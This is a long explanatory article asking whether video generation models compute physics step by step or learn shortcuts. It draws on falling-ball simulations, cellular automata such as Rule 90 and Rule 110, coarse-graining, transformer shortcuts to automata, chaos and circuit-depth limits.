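# Do video models simulate physics step by step or learn shortcuts to its results?

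## What is a video model, and what would it mean for one to simulate physics?

A video model is a neural network trained to generate or continue video. Given a text description, a still image or the first seconds of a clip, it produces footage of, for example, a ball rolling off a table. Engineers have long produced such motion with physics simulators, programs that contain the laws of motion and apply them over and over. A video model is not given these laws. It learns from a very large collection of videos, yet the balls in its clips mostly fall, speed up on the way down and stop at the floor. Researchers disagree about how the model computes this motion. Training may have built something like a simulator inside the network, found a quicker route to the same answer, or only taught the network patterns that work for common footage and fail in uncommon cases.

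In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led the video ranking on Arena, while ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 held fifth to seventh place, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Arena users vote between models' outputs without knowing which model made each one. Their votes measure which clips people prefer to watch, so a clip can win even if a ball in it lands a tenth of a second early.

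### From noise to footage

Most current video models use diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a clip. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* calls it the "de facto standard" for generating images, audio and video. Diffusion runs on a compressed version of the video because raw video has too many pixels to process directly.

The compression is done by an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder turns a clip into a smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into pixels. *FrameForge* (2026), which builds on Tencent's open model HunyuanVideo 1.5, reports that HunyuanVideo's encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 each and time by a factor of 4, and keeps 32 numbers at each remaining position. A five-second clip of 121 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels therefore becomes 31 slices of 45 × 80 positions, or about 3.6 million numbers, down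 from 335 million. At 24 frames per second, a fall lasting 0.64 seconds fills about 15 frames, or about four slices of the latent. Some detail could be lost at this step, regardless of how well the rest of the model handles physics. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small video models on clips of moving balls. They first checked that their autoencoder could encode and decode such clips accurately, so errors in the motion had to come from the rest of the model.

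The rest of the model is a network that removes noise. In training, it receives a clean latent z₀ mixed with random noise ε. In a common version of the method, called flow matching, the mixture is

z_s = (1 − s) z₀ + s ε,

where s runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network has to estimate the direction from clip to noise, v = ε − z₀, and training penalises the squared error of the estimate. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise, estimates v, moves the latent a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats, often a few dozen times. Each pass is a denoising step. The decoder then turns the finished latent into video.

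Papers commonly call s "time" and v "velocity", but neither refers to the time or velocity of the ball on screen. Ten steps into a fifty-step denoising run, a model of this kind has a rough, noisy version of the whole fall, including the landing, rather than only the first fifth of the fall.

The noise-removing network is usually a transformer, the same architecture that underlies language models. It cuts the latent into small patches, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens, with weights that the network computes anew for each input. *WorldCrafter* (2026) explains that in a conventional model such as Alibaba's Wan 2.1, every token in the clip can attend to every other token at each denoising step. Every frame therefore has access to both "past and future context" (*ABot-World-0*,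 2026). In this process, called joint generation, the model produces all frames together, so the frame where the ball touches the floor can influence the frames where it is still in the air.

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the report that accompanied the video model Sora, shows three videos that Sora made by extending the same generated segment backwards in time. The three videos begin differently and arrive at the same ending. A program that only runs forwards from a starting state cannot extend a video backwards in this way.

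Joint generation has its price. The cost of attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, as *VIGOR* (2026) points out, and no frame is ready until all of them are. Autoregressive generation avoids the wait by producing frames, or short windows of frames, in order, each from those already produced. *BAgger* (2025) writes this as a product of conditional probabilities,

p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1}),

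with one factor for each frame given all the earlier ones. Interactive models, where a user steers through a generated scene with keyboard and mouse, need something of this sort, because the user's next action does not exist yet when the model draws the current frame. Many are hybrids. According to *BiWM* (2026), a common compromise lets frames influence each other in both directions within a short window but only forwards from one window to the next.

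The order in which a video model generates frames is weak evidence of whether it simulates physics step by step. An autoregressive diffusion model generates frames in sequence, but it still produces each one by removing noise, and it might set the ball's next position by imitating a similar clip from training. A joint model generates all the frames together, but it has many layers in each pass and many passes in each run, so it could compute a chain of small physical updates internally.

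### One ball, three methods

A classical simulator has three ingredients. The state z is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment; for a falling ball, its height and its velocity are enough. The rule F gives the rate at which each number in the state is changing. The time step δ is the interval by which the simulator advances in one update. Kang and colleagues write the update as

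z(t+1) ≈ z(t) + δF(z(t)),

or in words: take the present state, work out how fast everything is changing, and carry on at that rate for a short while. Drawing the picture is a separate job, which a rendering function does from the finished states.

When a ball is dropped from 2 metres on Earth with no air resistance, gravity adds 9.81 metres per second to its downward speed every second. In a simulation with a time step of 0.01 seconds, each update lowers the ball by its current speed times 0.01 seconds and then raises the speed by 0.0981 metres per second.

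| Updates done | Simulated time (s) | Height (m) | Downward speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.000 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.999 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.997 | 0.294 |
| 63 | 0.63 | 0.084 | 6.180 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.022 | 6.278 |
| 65 | 0.65 | −0.040 | 6.377 |

After 64 updates the ball is about 2 centimetres above the floor, and the next update would put it below. A straight line between those two heights gives a landing time of 0.644 seconds.

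School physics gives the fall time in a single calculation. A ball that starts at rest and gains speed steadily has an average speed of half its final speed, or gt/2, so in time t it falls ½gt². Setting that equal to the height h, here 2 metres, gives t = √(2h/g) = √(4/9.81), or 0.639 seconds. The same reasoning gives the height at any moment, 2 − ½gt², so a program could fill in every frame of a video at once, without using one frame to calculate the next.

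Now suppose a program contains no law, only a store of recorded falls and their durations. It copies the duration of the nearest recorded case, a drop from 1.9 metres that took 0.622 seconds. This answer is 0.016 seconds too short, about half a frame at 30 frames per second, and no viewer would notice. A slightly better program averages the durations of the drops from 1.9 and 2.1 metres and gets 0.6384 seconds, where the formula gives 0.6386. Its error is about 25 times smaller than the simulator's, even though it uses no law, so accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show that a program is applying one.

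If the ball falls on Mars instead, where gravity is 3.71 metres per second squared, the simulator needs only one number in its rule changed. It takes 104 updates to bring the ball within about a centimetre of the floor, and lands it at 1.043 seconds. The formula, with the same change, gives 1.038. The program that copies still gives 0.622 seconds, because every fall in its store happened on Earth, and averaging two neighbours does no better. Its ball lands about 0.4 seconds, or 12 frames, too early, which is plainly wrong on screen. Adding Martian clips to the store would fix the answer for Mars but not for the Moon.

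The 64 updates are a step-by-step simulation because the program computes each state from the one just before it by a local rule. The formula is an exact shortcut, a computation that gives the same answer as step-by-step simulation on every input with far fewer steps in sequence. (The simulator lands the ball slightly late, at 0.644 rather than 0.639, but there is an exact shortcut to that answer too. The simulator uses speeds of 0, gδ, 2gδ and so on, so after n updates the ball has dropped exactly gδ²n(n−1)/2.) Copying the nearest recorded fall is a heuristic, a rule that takes little computation and gives nearly the right answer on common cases but fails on others. Kang and colleagues call this heuristic "case-based" generalisation, and Mars is out of distribution for it, meaning outside the range of recorded falls.

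This test is fair only if the model's input indicates how strong gravity is. A caption could mention Mars. Three frames of the fall would also be enough in principle, because the distance the ball falls between frames increases each time by g times the frame interval squared, which at 30 frames per second is about 11 millimetres on Earth and 4 on Mars. Kang and colleagues gave their models three opening frames, enough to infer the balls' velocities. However, they kept gravity constant and instead tested the models on balls with sizes and speeds outside the training range, where the models failed.

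### Simulators approximate too

The update rule uses "≈" because the ball speeds up during each hundredth of a second, while the simulator treats its speed as constant. Here that introduces an error of 5 thousandths of a second. A bigger error occurs at the floor, where update 65 puts the ball 4 centimetres underground, so a physics engine needs extra code to detect the overlap and correct it. Box2D, the game physics engine that Kang and colleagues used to produce their training clips, also advances in finite time steps, so their "ground truth" is itself an approximation, though a very good one for bouncing balls.

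So a video model may still be simulating physics even if its footage is slightly off. An engine's error differs from a heuristic's in how it responds to more computation and to new cases. Cutting the engine's time step to 0.001 seconds makes the simulated ball land 0.5 milliseconds late instead of 5, but takes ten times the computation. The same cut helps as much on Mars. The copying program's error depends on how far the new case is from its stored ones, and more computation doesn't reduce it.

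Kang and colleagues also call a video physically coherent if some sequence of states follows the update rule and, once rendered, gives exactly the video's frames. This definition concerns only the footage, so a clip can satisfy it whether the program that made it used updates, a formula or a copy that happened to fit. The question "Does the model simulate physics?" can therefore be about whether its videos obey the law or about how it computes them, and people confuse the two. The move to Mars exposes copying but doesn't distinguish the updates from the formula, since both give a landing time of about 1.04 seconds.

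### "World simulator" and "world model"

Much of the public argument started with Sora. In a February 2024 report, OpenAI wrote that scaling up video models is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It cited scenes that stayed consistent as the camera moved, people and objects that often (though not always) persisted while out of view, and a painter whose strokes remained on the canvas. Sora could also render the video game *Minecraft* while controlling the player. OpenAI acknowledged that Sora got basic interactions such as shattering glass wrong, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Its claim was about where scaling would lead, and was weaker than the phrase "world simulators" in the report's title suggests. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora, but similar claims have continued. When Google launched Gemini Omni in May 2026, it advertised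 an improved intuitive understanding of gravity, kinetic energy and fluid dynamics, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues) lays out the arguments for and against the idea that video models learn physics. Proponents argue that predicting how a video continues forces a model to learn physics, because it is hard to guess the next frame without some understanding of how objects move and that they fall down. They add that language models gained impressive abilities from an equally simple task, predicting the next word. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches can never intervene, so it has little chance of telling causes from correlations. They also say that a model can produce realistic video just by reproducing common patterns from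 its vast training footage.

The sceptics are right that successful prediction cannot by itself show that a model has learned the law, since the program that averaged two recorded falls predicted the landing better than a simulator did. But their argument shows only that patterns could be enough for realism, not that a given model relies on them. Real footage contains an enormous variety of falls, and at some point one general rule may be easier for a network to learn than a separate pattern for every case. Motamed and colleagues sensibly addressed this problem by building a benchmark, Physics-IQ, around unusual events, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck standing in the middle.

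A second disagreement is over the term "world model". In the wide sense it means any learned model that predicts how an environment changes, and *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) applies it to video generators. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWorldLib*, define it more narrowly, as a model that builds internal representations from perception, simulates the consequences of actions, and has long-term memory. They start from the usual formula, a probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) for the next state given the present state and an action, which is the simulator's update with an action and some uncertainty added. They explicitly exclude text-to-video generation, including Sora, even though part of the team works at Kuaishou, which is best known in this field for its video generator Kling. They say text-to-video generation lacks complex perceptual input and does not interact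 with the world, but they grant that generating video demonstrates some understanding of physics.

The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* says the definition fits the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and conflicts with that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has presented Google's Veo as a step towards world models. *BAgger* argues that models using joint generation are "not well suited to serve as true world models" because they produce clips of fixed length and ignore the order of cause and effect.

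These requirements are reasonable for a system that has to guide a robot, but they cover only its inputs and outputs, not the calculation in between. An interactive model could respond to every key press, remember the whole room, and still make a dropped ball fall by copying the nearest clip it learned from. It is also possible that a text-to-video model that meets no part of the OpenWorldLib definition calculates the fall one small update at a time.

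## When can a physical system's future be computed without running every step?

A school formula gives the exact height of a dropped ball at any moment, which is a shortcut past computing every earlier moment. Nobody has a formula like that for a glass of water tipped off a table, so a physics engine has to compute the splash in small time steps. A video model makes a passable splash without an engine, so it matters whether there is a faster way to compute the right answer that the model could have learned.

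The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram thinks that many systems have no shortcut to their future. He calls a system computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome with less work than running the system. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he treats every natural process as a computation. Predicting the process also takes computation, and he holds that neither people nor AI systems can do computations more sophisticated than the process's own, so they can't count on jumping ahead. He argues that science still works because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects of its behaviour that take only limited effort to work out, and scientists mostly study those.

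Demis Hassabis is more hopeful. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary rather than a quantum computer, can efficiently discover and model any pattern in nature. His favourite example is protein folding. A typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, yet it folds into the right one within milliseconds, so something in the physics must guide it there. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned enough of that pattern from proteins with known shapes to predict the shapes of new ones.

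Hassabis gave his reasons in July 2025, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He argued that mountains, orbits and living things have structure because they have survived long processes of selection, and that a neural network can learn this structure. Simulating fluids takes enormous amounts of computation, and Hassabis, who used to write physics engines for games, remembers how painful they are to build. Yet he said Google's Veo, which was trained on videos, models liquids "surprisingly well", including clear liquid squeezed out of a hydraulic press. He supposed that Veo had extracted a "lower dimensional manifold", which means roughly that a few well-chosen numbers can describe how the liquid moves without tracking the position of every part.

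That is a guess about the mechanism, based on how the footage looks. Hassabis was more careful in *The Future of Intelligence*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast. He described a benchmark of balls rolling down tracks that DeepMind was building with game engines, and said the models approximate Newton's laws well enough to look realistic at a casual glance but not accurately enough for robotics. Ten months later, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) advertised "advanced physics" in DeepMind's newest interactive model, but this is a promotional claim, not a measurement.

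Wolfram and Hassabis disagree less than they seem to. When Fridman asked about simple rule-based systems that produce complex behaviour, Hassabis replied that a computer could simulate them forwards and that this would probably be efficient enough. In complexity theory, a method is efficient if the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Running a system step by step is usually efficient in this sense, so an irreducible system can satisfy Hassabis's conjecture without a shortcut. His remark about Veo goes further, because it suggests that a network produces the splash with less computation than a fluid simulation. Semafor's *DeepMind’s new AI Genie 3 could change physics modeling* (2025) based the same hope on the sea spray in an earlier Genie model, but said the model did not understand any physics.

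The word "discover" is a weaker part of the conjecture, because a process can take little computation to run and still be impossible to learn efficiently from its outputs (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This follows if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes that they do. The same paper, *Learning with Simulators*, proves that a learner can still label the data from such a process accurately if the labels follow a fixed rule from a simple enough family, but that is a much smaller task than generating the process's future. Hassabis allowed for exceptions to his conjecture, telling Fridman that factoring large numbers, and perhaps man-made things generally, might have no pattern to learn.

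### Formulas and repeated squaring

A weight bobbing on an ideal spring has the position

x(t) = A cos(2πt/P),

where A is how far somebody pulled it down and P is the time for one full bob. The formula gives the position after an hour as cheaply as the position after a second. A network fitted to examples won't necessarily find it, though. Wolfram trained small networks on a stretch of a curve like this one, and they reproduced the stretch but went wrong as soon as the curve continued past it. Larger networks helped without solving the problem. He grants that training on a whole family of such curves would fix it, but he regards that as recognising something seen before.

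Many systems without a tidy formula have a linear update, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. One step then multiplies the state z by a fixed matrix M, a square table of weights:

z(t+1) = M z(t), so z(t+1,024) = M¹⁰²⁴ z(t).

Squaring M gives M², which advances the system two steps. Squaring again gives M⁴, and ten squarings in total give M¹⁰²⁴. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, multiplying the matching powers of M advances the system 1,000 steps.

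The falling-ball simulator is linear in this sense if its state is (h, v, 1), where h is the height and v is the downward speed. With time step δ and gravity g, the rows of M are (1, −δ, 0), (0, 1, gδ) and (0, 0, 1). Squaring M six times gives M⁶⁴, whose top row is (1, −64δ, −2016gδ²). For a ball at rest 2 metres up, with δ at 0.01 seconds, that row gives a height of 2 − 1.978 = 0.022 metres, the same height that the 64 separate updates gave.

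Repeated squaring gives only the last frame of a video, so computing every frame requires another method. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard one called a parallel scan, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Given enough processors, this recovers all T states of a linear system in time proportional to log T.

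Repeated squaring reduces serial depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another however many processors are available, but it can increase the total amount of arithmetic. Suppose each new value in a row of a million cells is a weighted sum of three old ones, with weights that vary along the row. Running 1,024 steps takes about 3 billion multiplications. The last of the ten squarings alone takes about a trillion, because by then each row of the matrix has 1,025 weights. Wolfram's definition is based on the total amount of work, so by his standard this is not a shortcut. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers in each pass and does many operations in parallel within each layer, so a video model is often limited more by serial depth than by total arithmetic.

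### Rule 90

Wolfram's favourite test cases are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 (white) or 1 (black), where a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns the middle cell a next value of 0 or 1 for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered 0 to 255.

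Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. This operation is called XOR, written ⊕:

aₙ(t+1) = aₙ₋₁(t) ⊕ aₙ₊₁(t).

Applying the rule twice gives

aₙ(t+2) = aₙ₋₂(t) ⊕ aₙ(t) ⊕ aₙ(t) ⊕ aₙ₊₂(t) = aₙ₋₂(t) ⊕ aₙ₊₂(t),

because anything XORed with itself is 0, so the two middle terms cancel. The result is Rule 90 again with the neighbours twice as far away. Doubling again gives four steps, then eight, and in general a jump of 2ᵏ steps is a single XOR of the two cells 2ᵏ places to the left and right. To find a cell's value 1,024 steps from now, one XORs two cells of the present row. The step-by-step route to that one value takes 524,800 XORs. A jump of 1,000 steps takes six rounds, one for each power of two in the sum above.

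This shortcut reduces both work and depth, and it is exact for every starting row. Rule 90 produces what looks like noise from a random row, so a complicated appearance is poor evidence that a system is irreducible. The shortcut depends on the middle terms cancelling. They don't cancel in Rule 30, because it XORs the left neighbour with a value that is 1 if either the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.

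### Coarse-graining

Predicting a system often doesn't require its full detail. An office holds around 10²⁵ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that a molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the room's temperature is easy to predict. Replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that follows its own rule is called coarse-graining. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested how often it works on Wolfram's 256 rules.

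Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, group the cells into blocks of N and choose a projection P that turns each block into a single coarse cell, throwing information away. They then look for a coarse rule B that keeps pace with the original rule A:

P(A run for N steps) = B run for one step on P(the starting row).

For every starting row, running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give exactly the same row as blurring first and then running the coarse rule.

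Rule 146 is one of the seemingly random rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and made each coarse cell black only if all three cells in its block were black. The coarse system then follows Rule 128, where a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This works because, under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, and so only from nine in a row three steps earlier, which fill the block and its two neighbouring blocks. Solid black patches therefore shrink at a steady rate, whatever the speckle around them does. Rule 128 also has a closed formula, in which a cell is black after t steps if and only if it and the t cells on each side of it all started black. The formula can therefore predict the solid patches in Rule 146 without running every step, but it doesn't predict the speckle.

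Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. Twelve of the remaining 16 are Rules 30, 45 and 106 and their symmetric variants, which all look random. The other four are Rule 154 and its variants, which behave simply. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not tell whether these 16 rules have no coarse-graining or whether finding one would take more computing power than they had.

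The count of 240 somewhat overstates the method's success. It includes Rule 110, the only one of the 256 rules with a proof of irreducibility at the time, but the coarse version of Rule 110 is Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. This coarse-graining works because a coarse cell is black only for the block 01010, a pattern that Rule 110 never produces. The prediction that this pattern will never appear is correct but nearly useless. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld later argued that almost every rule can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, but those coarse versions may also leave little worth predicting. They also called Wolfram's definition of irreducibility "somewhat loose", because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine.

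A coarse rule usually still has to be run step by step, though it takes N times fewer steps than the original. It lets you compute the final state directly only if it is itself reducible, as Rule 128 is. Still, coarse-graining is probably the strongest argument for Hassabis's guess about Veo. Someone watching a splash notices the sheet of water and the rough size of the drops, but can't check where each drop went. If those visible features follow a simpler rule of their own, a network could learn that rule from footage, but nobody has shown that they do for splashes in general.

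Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters to predict how a cellular automaton evolves, using 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. When tested on new examples, the network got the simple regions right but the complicated regions only "vaguely right". One modest network's failure is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, especially since Wolfram mentions sudden improvements during training and can't rule out more.

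### How a transformer can skip steps

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied machines with a small memory that receive an input at every step. Such a machine, a semiautomaton, has a finite set of states Q and an update

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where q is the state, σ_t is the input at step t, and δ here is the update rule, not a time step. A character in a simple video game works like this if the state is its position and the inputs are key presses. To simulate the machine for T steps, a network has to output the correct state at every step, for every possible sequence of inputs.

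A network could simulate T steps with T layers, one per step. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each length T, that simulate the machine exactly with depth o(T), meaning that depth divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows. Depths of √T and log T qualify, but T/2 does not. This definition alone would admit a very wide network that memorises the answer to every input sequence, so they concentrate on networks whose width grows only polynomially.

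Shortcuts of depth O(log T) always exist. In the construction, the network tracks how inputs change every possible state, instead of tracking only the current state. Suppose a character stands on one of four squares in a row, with a wall at each end, and the inputs are "right" and "left". Where the character ends up depends on where it starts, but a table can list where an input leads from each square, even if the actual starting square is unknown. Applying one input's table and then the next input's gives a third table for the combined effect of both.

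| Starting square | After right, right | After left, left | After right, right, left, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last column comes from the two before it. Two moves right take a character from square 3 to square 4, and two moves left then take it from square 4 to square 2. The moves must stay in order but can be grouped in any way, so the network can combine moves 1 and 2 at the same time as moves 3 and 4, then combine the results, and continue like this for longer sequences. Each round of layers doubles the number of moves that each result covers. A hundred moves need seven rounds, since 2⁷ is 128. This is repeated squaring again, with a table of outcomes in place of the matrix.

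The table needs one entry per state, which is manageable for four squares but impractical for most physical systems. A row of 30 black-or-white cells has about a billion states. Linear systems avoid this problem because a small matrix can replace the table. The theorem therefore covers any machine with a small memory, but it gives no general method for computing a splash without running every step.

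Some machines need only constant depth, meaning the same number of layers however long the sequence is. The simplest is a light switch whose inputs are "toggle" and "do nothing". One attention layer can count all the toggles at once, and if the light started off, it is now on if the count is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that constant depth is enough for every machine that is solvable, a term from algebra. Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 to break such a machine into counters that wrap round, like a clock, and memory units that an input can overwrite. The number of these parts depends on the machine, not on the length of the sequence. For a character moving on a row of squares with walls, two layers are enough for any length of row. The exceptions are machines that can shuffle five or more objects in every possible way, or nearly so. Constant depth and polynomial width are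 not enough for those machines unless two classes of problem that complexity theorists believe are different are in fact the same.

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, similar to GPT-2 and with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 machines with sequences of 100 random inputs. The networks saw at most a million sequences out of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, so they could not have succeeded by memorising them. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences, with far fewer layers than steps. Machines with more complex algebra needed deeper networks. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse over time. In a few networks, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that did flat counting and others that located the last time the character touched a wall, as in their two-layer construction. They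 do not claim that the trained networks follow the proofs throughout.

The networks did worse on sequences unlike those they were trained on. In training, half of the light switch's inputs were toggles. When the researchers changed that fraction, accuracy dropped on sequences with toggle counts that had been rare in training. A network that first counts the toggles and then decides whether the count is odd has to learn the second step separately for each count. In a million sequences of 100 fair coin flips, a count of heads above 75 most likely never occurs. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than 100 inputs, and randomly shifting the position labels in training helped only partly. Recurrent networks, which process one input at a time and carry the state along, stayed perfect in both tests. So did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to simulate step by step, in effect,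 by writing out intermediate states and attending mostly to recent ones.

The failing network used an exact shortcut for most of the computation and a heuristic at the end. A video model could do the same. If it shows a ball on Mars landing too early, it may have copied a clip from Earth, or it may have combined the motion sensibly and then looked up an intermediate quantity outside the range covered in training.

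### Chaos and parallel evaluation

Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can tabulate them, and most interesting updates are not linear. Gonzalez and colleagues asked when a computer can still evaluate such a system in parallel. The answer depends on how fast small errors grow, which physicists measure with the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance d₀ apart, the distance after time t is roughly

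d(t) ≈ d₀ e^{λt}.

More exactly, each step has a Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change before the step on the state after it. The exponent is the long-run average growth rate of the product of these matrices:

λ = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) log ‖J_T J_{T−1} ⋯ J_1‖.

When the Lyapunov exponent λ is negative, small errors die out. When it is positive, they grow exponentially, which usually indicates chaos. A forecast that starts with an error d₀ and tolerates an error Δ then lasts for about (1/λ) log(Δ/d₀). Gonzalez and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.02 for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations simplified from a model of atmospheric convection. At that rate, an initial error of one millionth reaches size 1 after about 13.5 units of time. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by less than 7 units.

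The parallel method they analysed begins by guessing the whole trajectory, s₁ to s_T, all at once. It then checks every step separately for how far s_t lies from where the update rule f would have sent s_{t−1}, and adds up the squares of these gaps:

L = ½ Σ ‖s_t − f_t(s_{t−1})‖².

Only the true trajectory makes L zero. To reduce L, the method approximates the update as linear near the current guess, solves the linear system with a parallel scan, takes the solution as its next guess and repeats. Each round has a serial depth of about log T. If the system is linear, the first round gives the exact trajectory. For a nonlinear system whose errors shrink fast enough, Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the number of rounds also grows like log T, so the total serial depth is about (log T)².

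The number of rounds rises sharply when λ passes zero. The method was tested on nine chaotic systems for 30,000 time steps, and also on an "observer" of each one, which is a copy continually corrected with measurements of the original so that its errors die out. Four of the nine show the range of results.

| System | λ | Rounds | λ of observer | Rounds for observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
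| ABC | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |

Using 30,000 rounds to compute 30,000 steps is worse than running the steps in order, since each round does far more arithmetic than a step. The sign of λ clearly matters a lot, but its size predicts the number of rounds poorly here, because the barely chaotic Rössler system needed about seven times as many as the ABC flow. In separate tests on recurrent networks, the method ran about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation when λ was well below zero and about ten times slower when it was well above.

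A chaotic system isn't necessarily irreducible in Wolfram's sense, because chaos concerns how errors grow, while irreducibility concerns how much work the answer takes even when there are no errors. Consider the rule "double x and drop the whole-number part". Any error doubles at every step, so the system is chaotic, with λ equal to log 2, or about 0.69. But doubling a number written in binary moves its digits one place to the left, so one can get the state after 1,000 steps by deleting the first 1,000 digits after the point and reading off the rest. This calculation is trivial once the starting digits are known, though chaos makes it hard to obtain enough of them.

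In a digital computer, by contrast, circuits pull each voltage back towards the level for 0 or 1, so small disturbances vanish within a step. Yet the computer can run programs that nobody knows how to shorten. The guarantee from Gonzalez and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes that errors shrink around every guess the method might make, but two voltages on either side of the switching point move apart.

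Chaos may also be less of an obstacle to a video model than to a weather forecaster. Gonzalez and colleagues explain the slow convergence with a trajectory that has a tiny error in its first state and then follows the rule perfectly. Its L is almost zero, but it soon ends up far from the true trajectory, so the method can't use L to measure how wrong it is. Suppose the trajectory belongs to a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which is chaotic when it swings hard. A forecaster who needed the true swing would fail with this trajectory. A video model that produced the same trajectory would show a double pendulum that obeys the law in every frame after the first, released from a position very slightly different from the one in the prompt.

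## Which calculations can a video model not shorten?

Repeated squaring, tables of outcomes and coarse-graining all shorten some calculations, but each works only when the system has a suitable structure. Complexity theorists believe that some calculations require a long chain of steps done in order, however many processors work on them. Predicting colliding balls is, in general, one of these. If the theorists are right, a video model with a fixed number of layers can't work out an arbitrarily long chain of collisions in one pass. The model makes many passes, because it removes noise in steps, but those passes may help much less than one would expect.

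### Circuits and serial depth

The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, n. Simulating n balls for n time steps is in P because a program can run the steps.

P doesn't account for whether operations could happen at the same time, so theorists use circuits to study that. A circuit passes bits through simple gates to reach a yes-or-no answer. The gates here are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on the same level can work at once, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input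 length n.

A problem belongs to the class TC if it has circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows no faster than some power of log n. The size limit rules out circuits that simply store every answer. In TC⁰, the lowest level of TC, the depth doesn't grow. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that this is still enough for adding, multiplying and telling whether a count is odd.

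*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) points out that circuits are a good model of transformers, which compute in parallel at a fixed depth. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others have proved that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, under standard assumptions about how precisely it stores numbers.

A problem in P is "P-complete" if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. The standard example is finding the output of a logic circuit for given inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, using the results of earlier gates to compute later ones. If circuits in TC could solve one P-complete problem, they could solve every problem in P.

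Almost nobody expects that, but nobody has ruled it out. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, July 2026) describes the separation as widely believed but unproved. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) still has to assume a smaller gap, between TC⁰ and the class that contains the five-object shuffles. So when researchers write that a shallow network "cannot" predict colliding balls, they mean that it can't if the separation holds.

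### Rule 110 and the billiard-ball computer

Under Rule 110, a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black. From many starting rows, the rule produces a repeating background crossed by gliders, small patterns that travel sideways and change when they collide. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110 is Turing-complete, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. In Cook's construction, gliders carry the data and process it by colliding.

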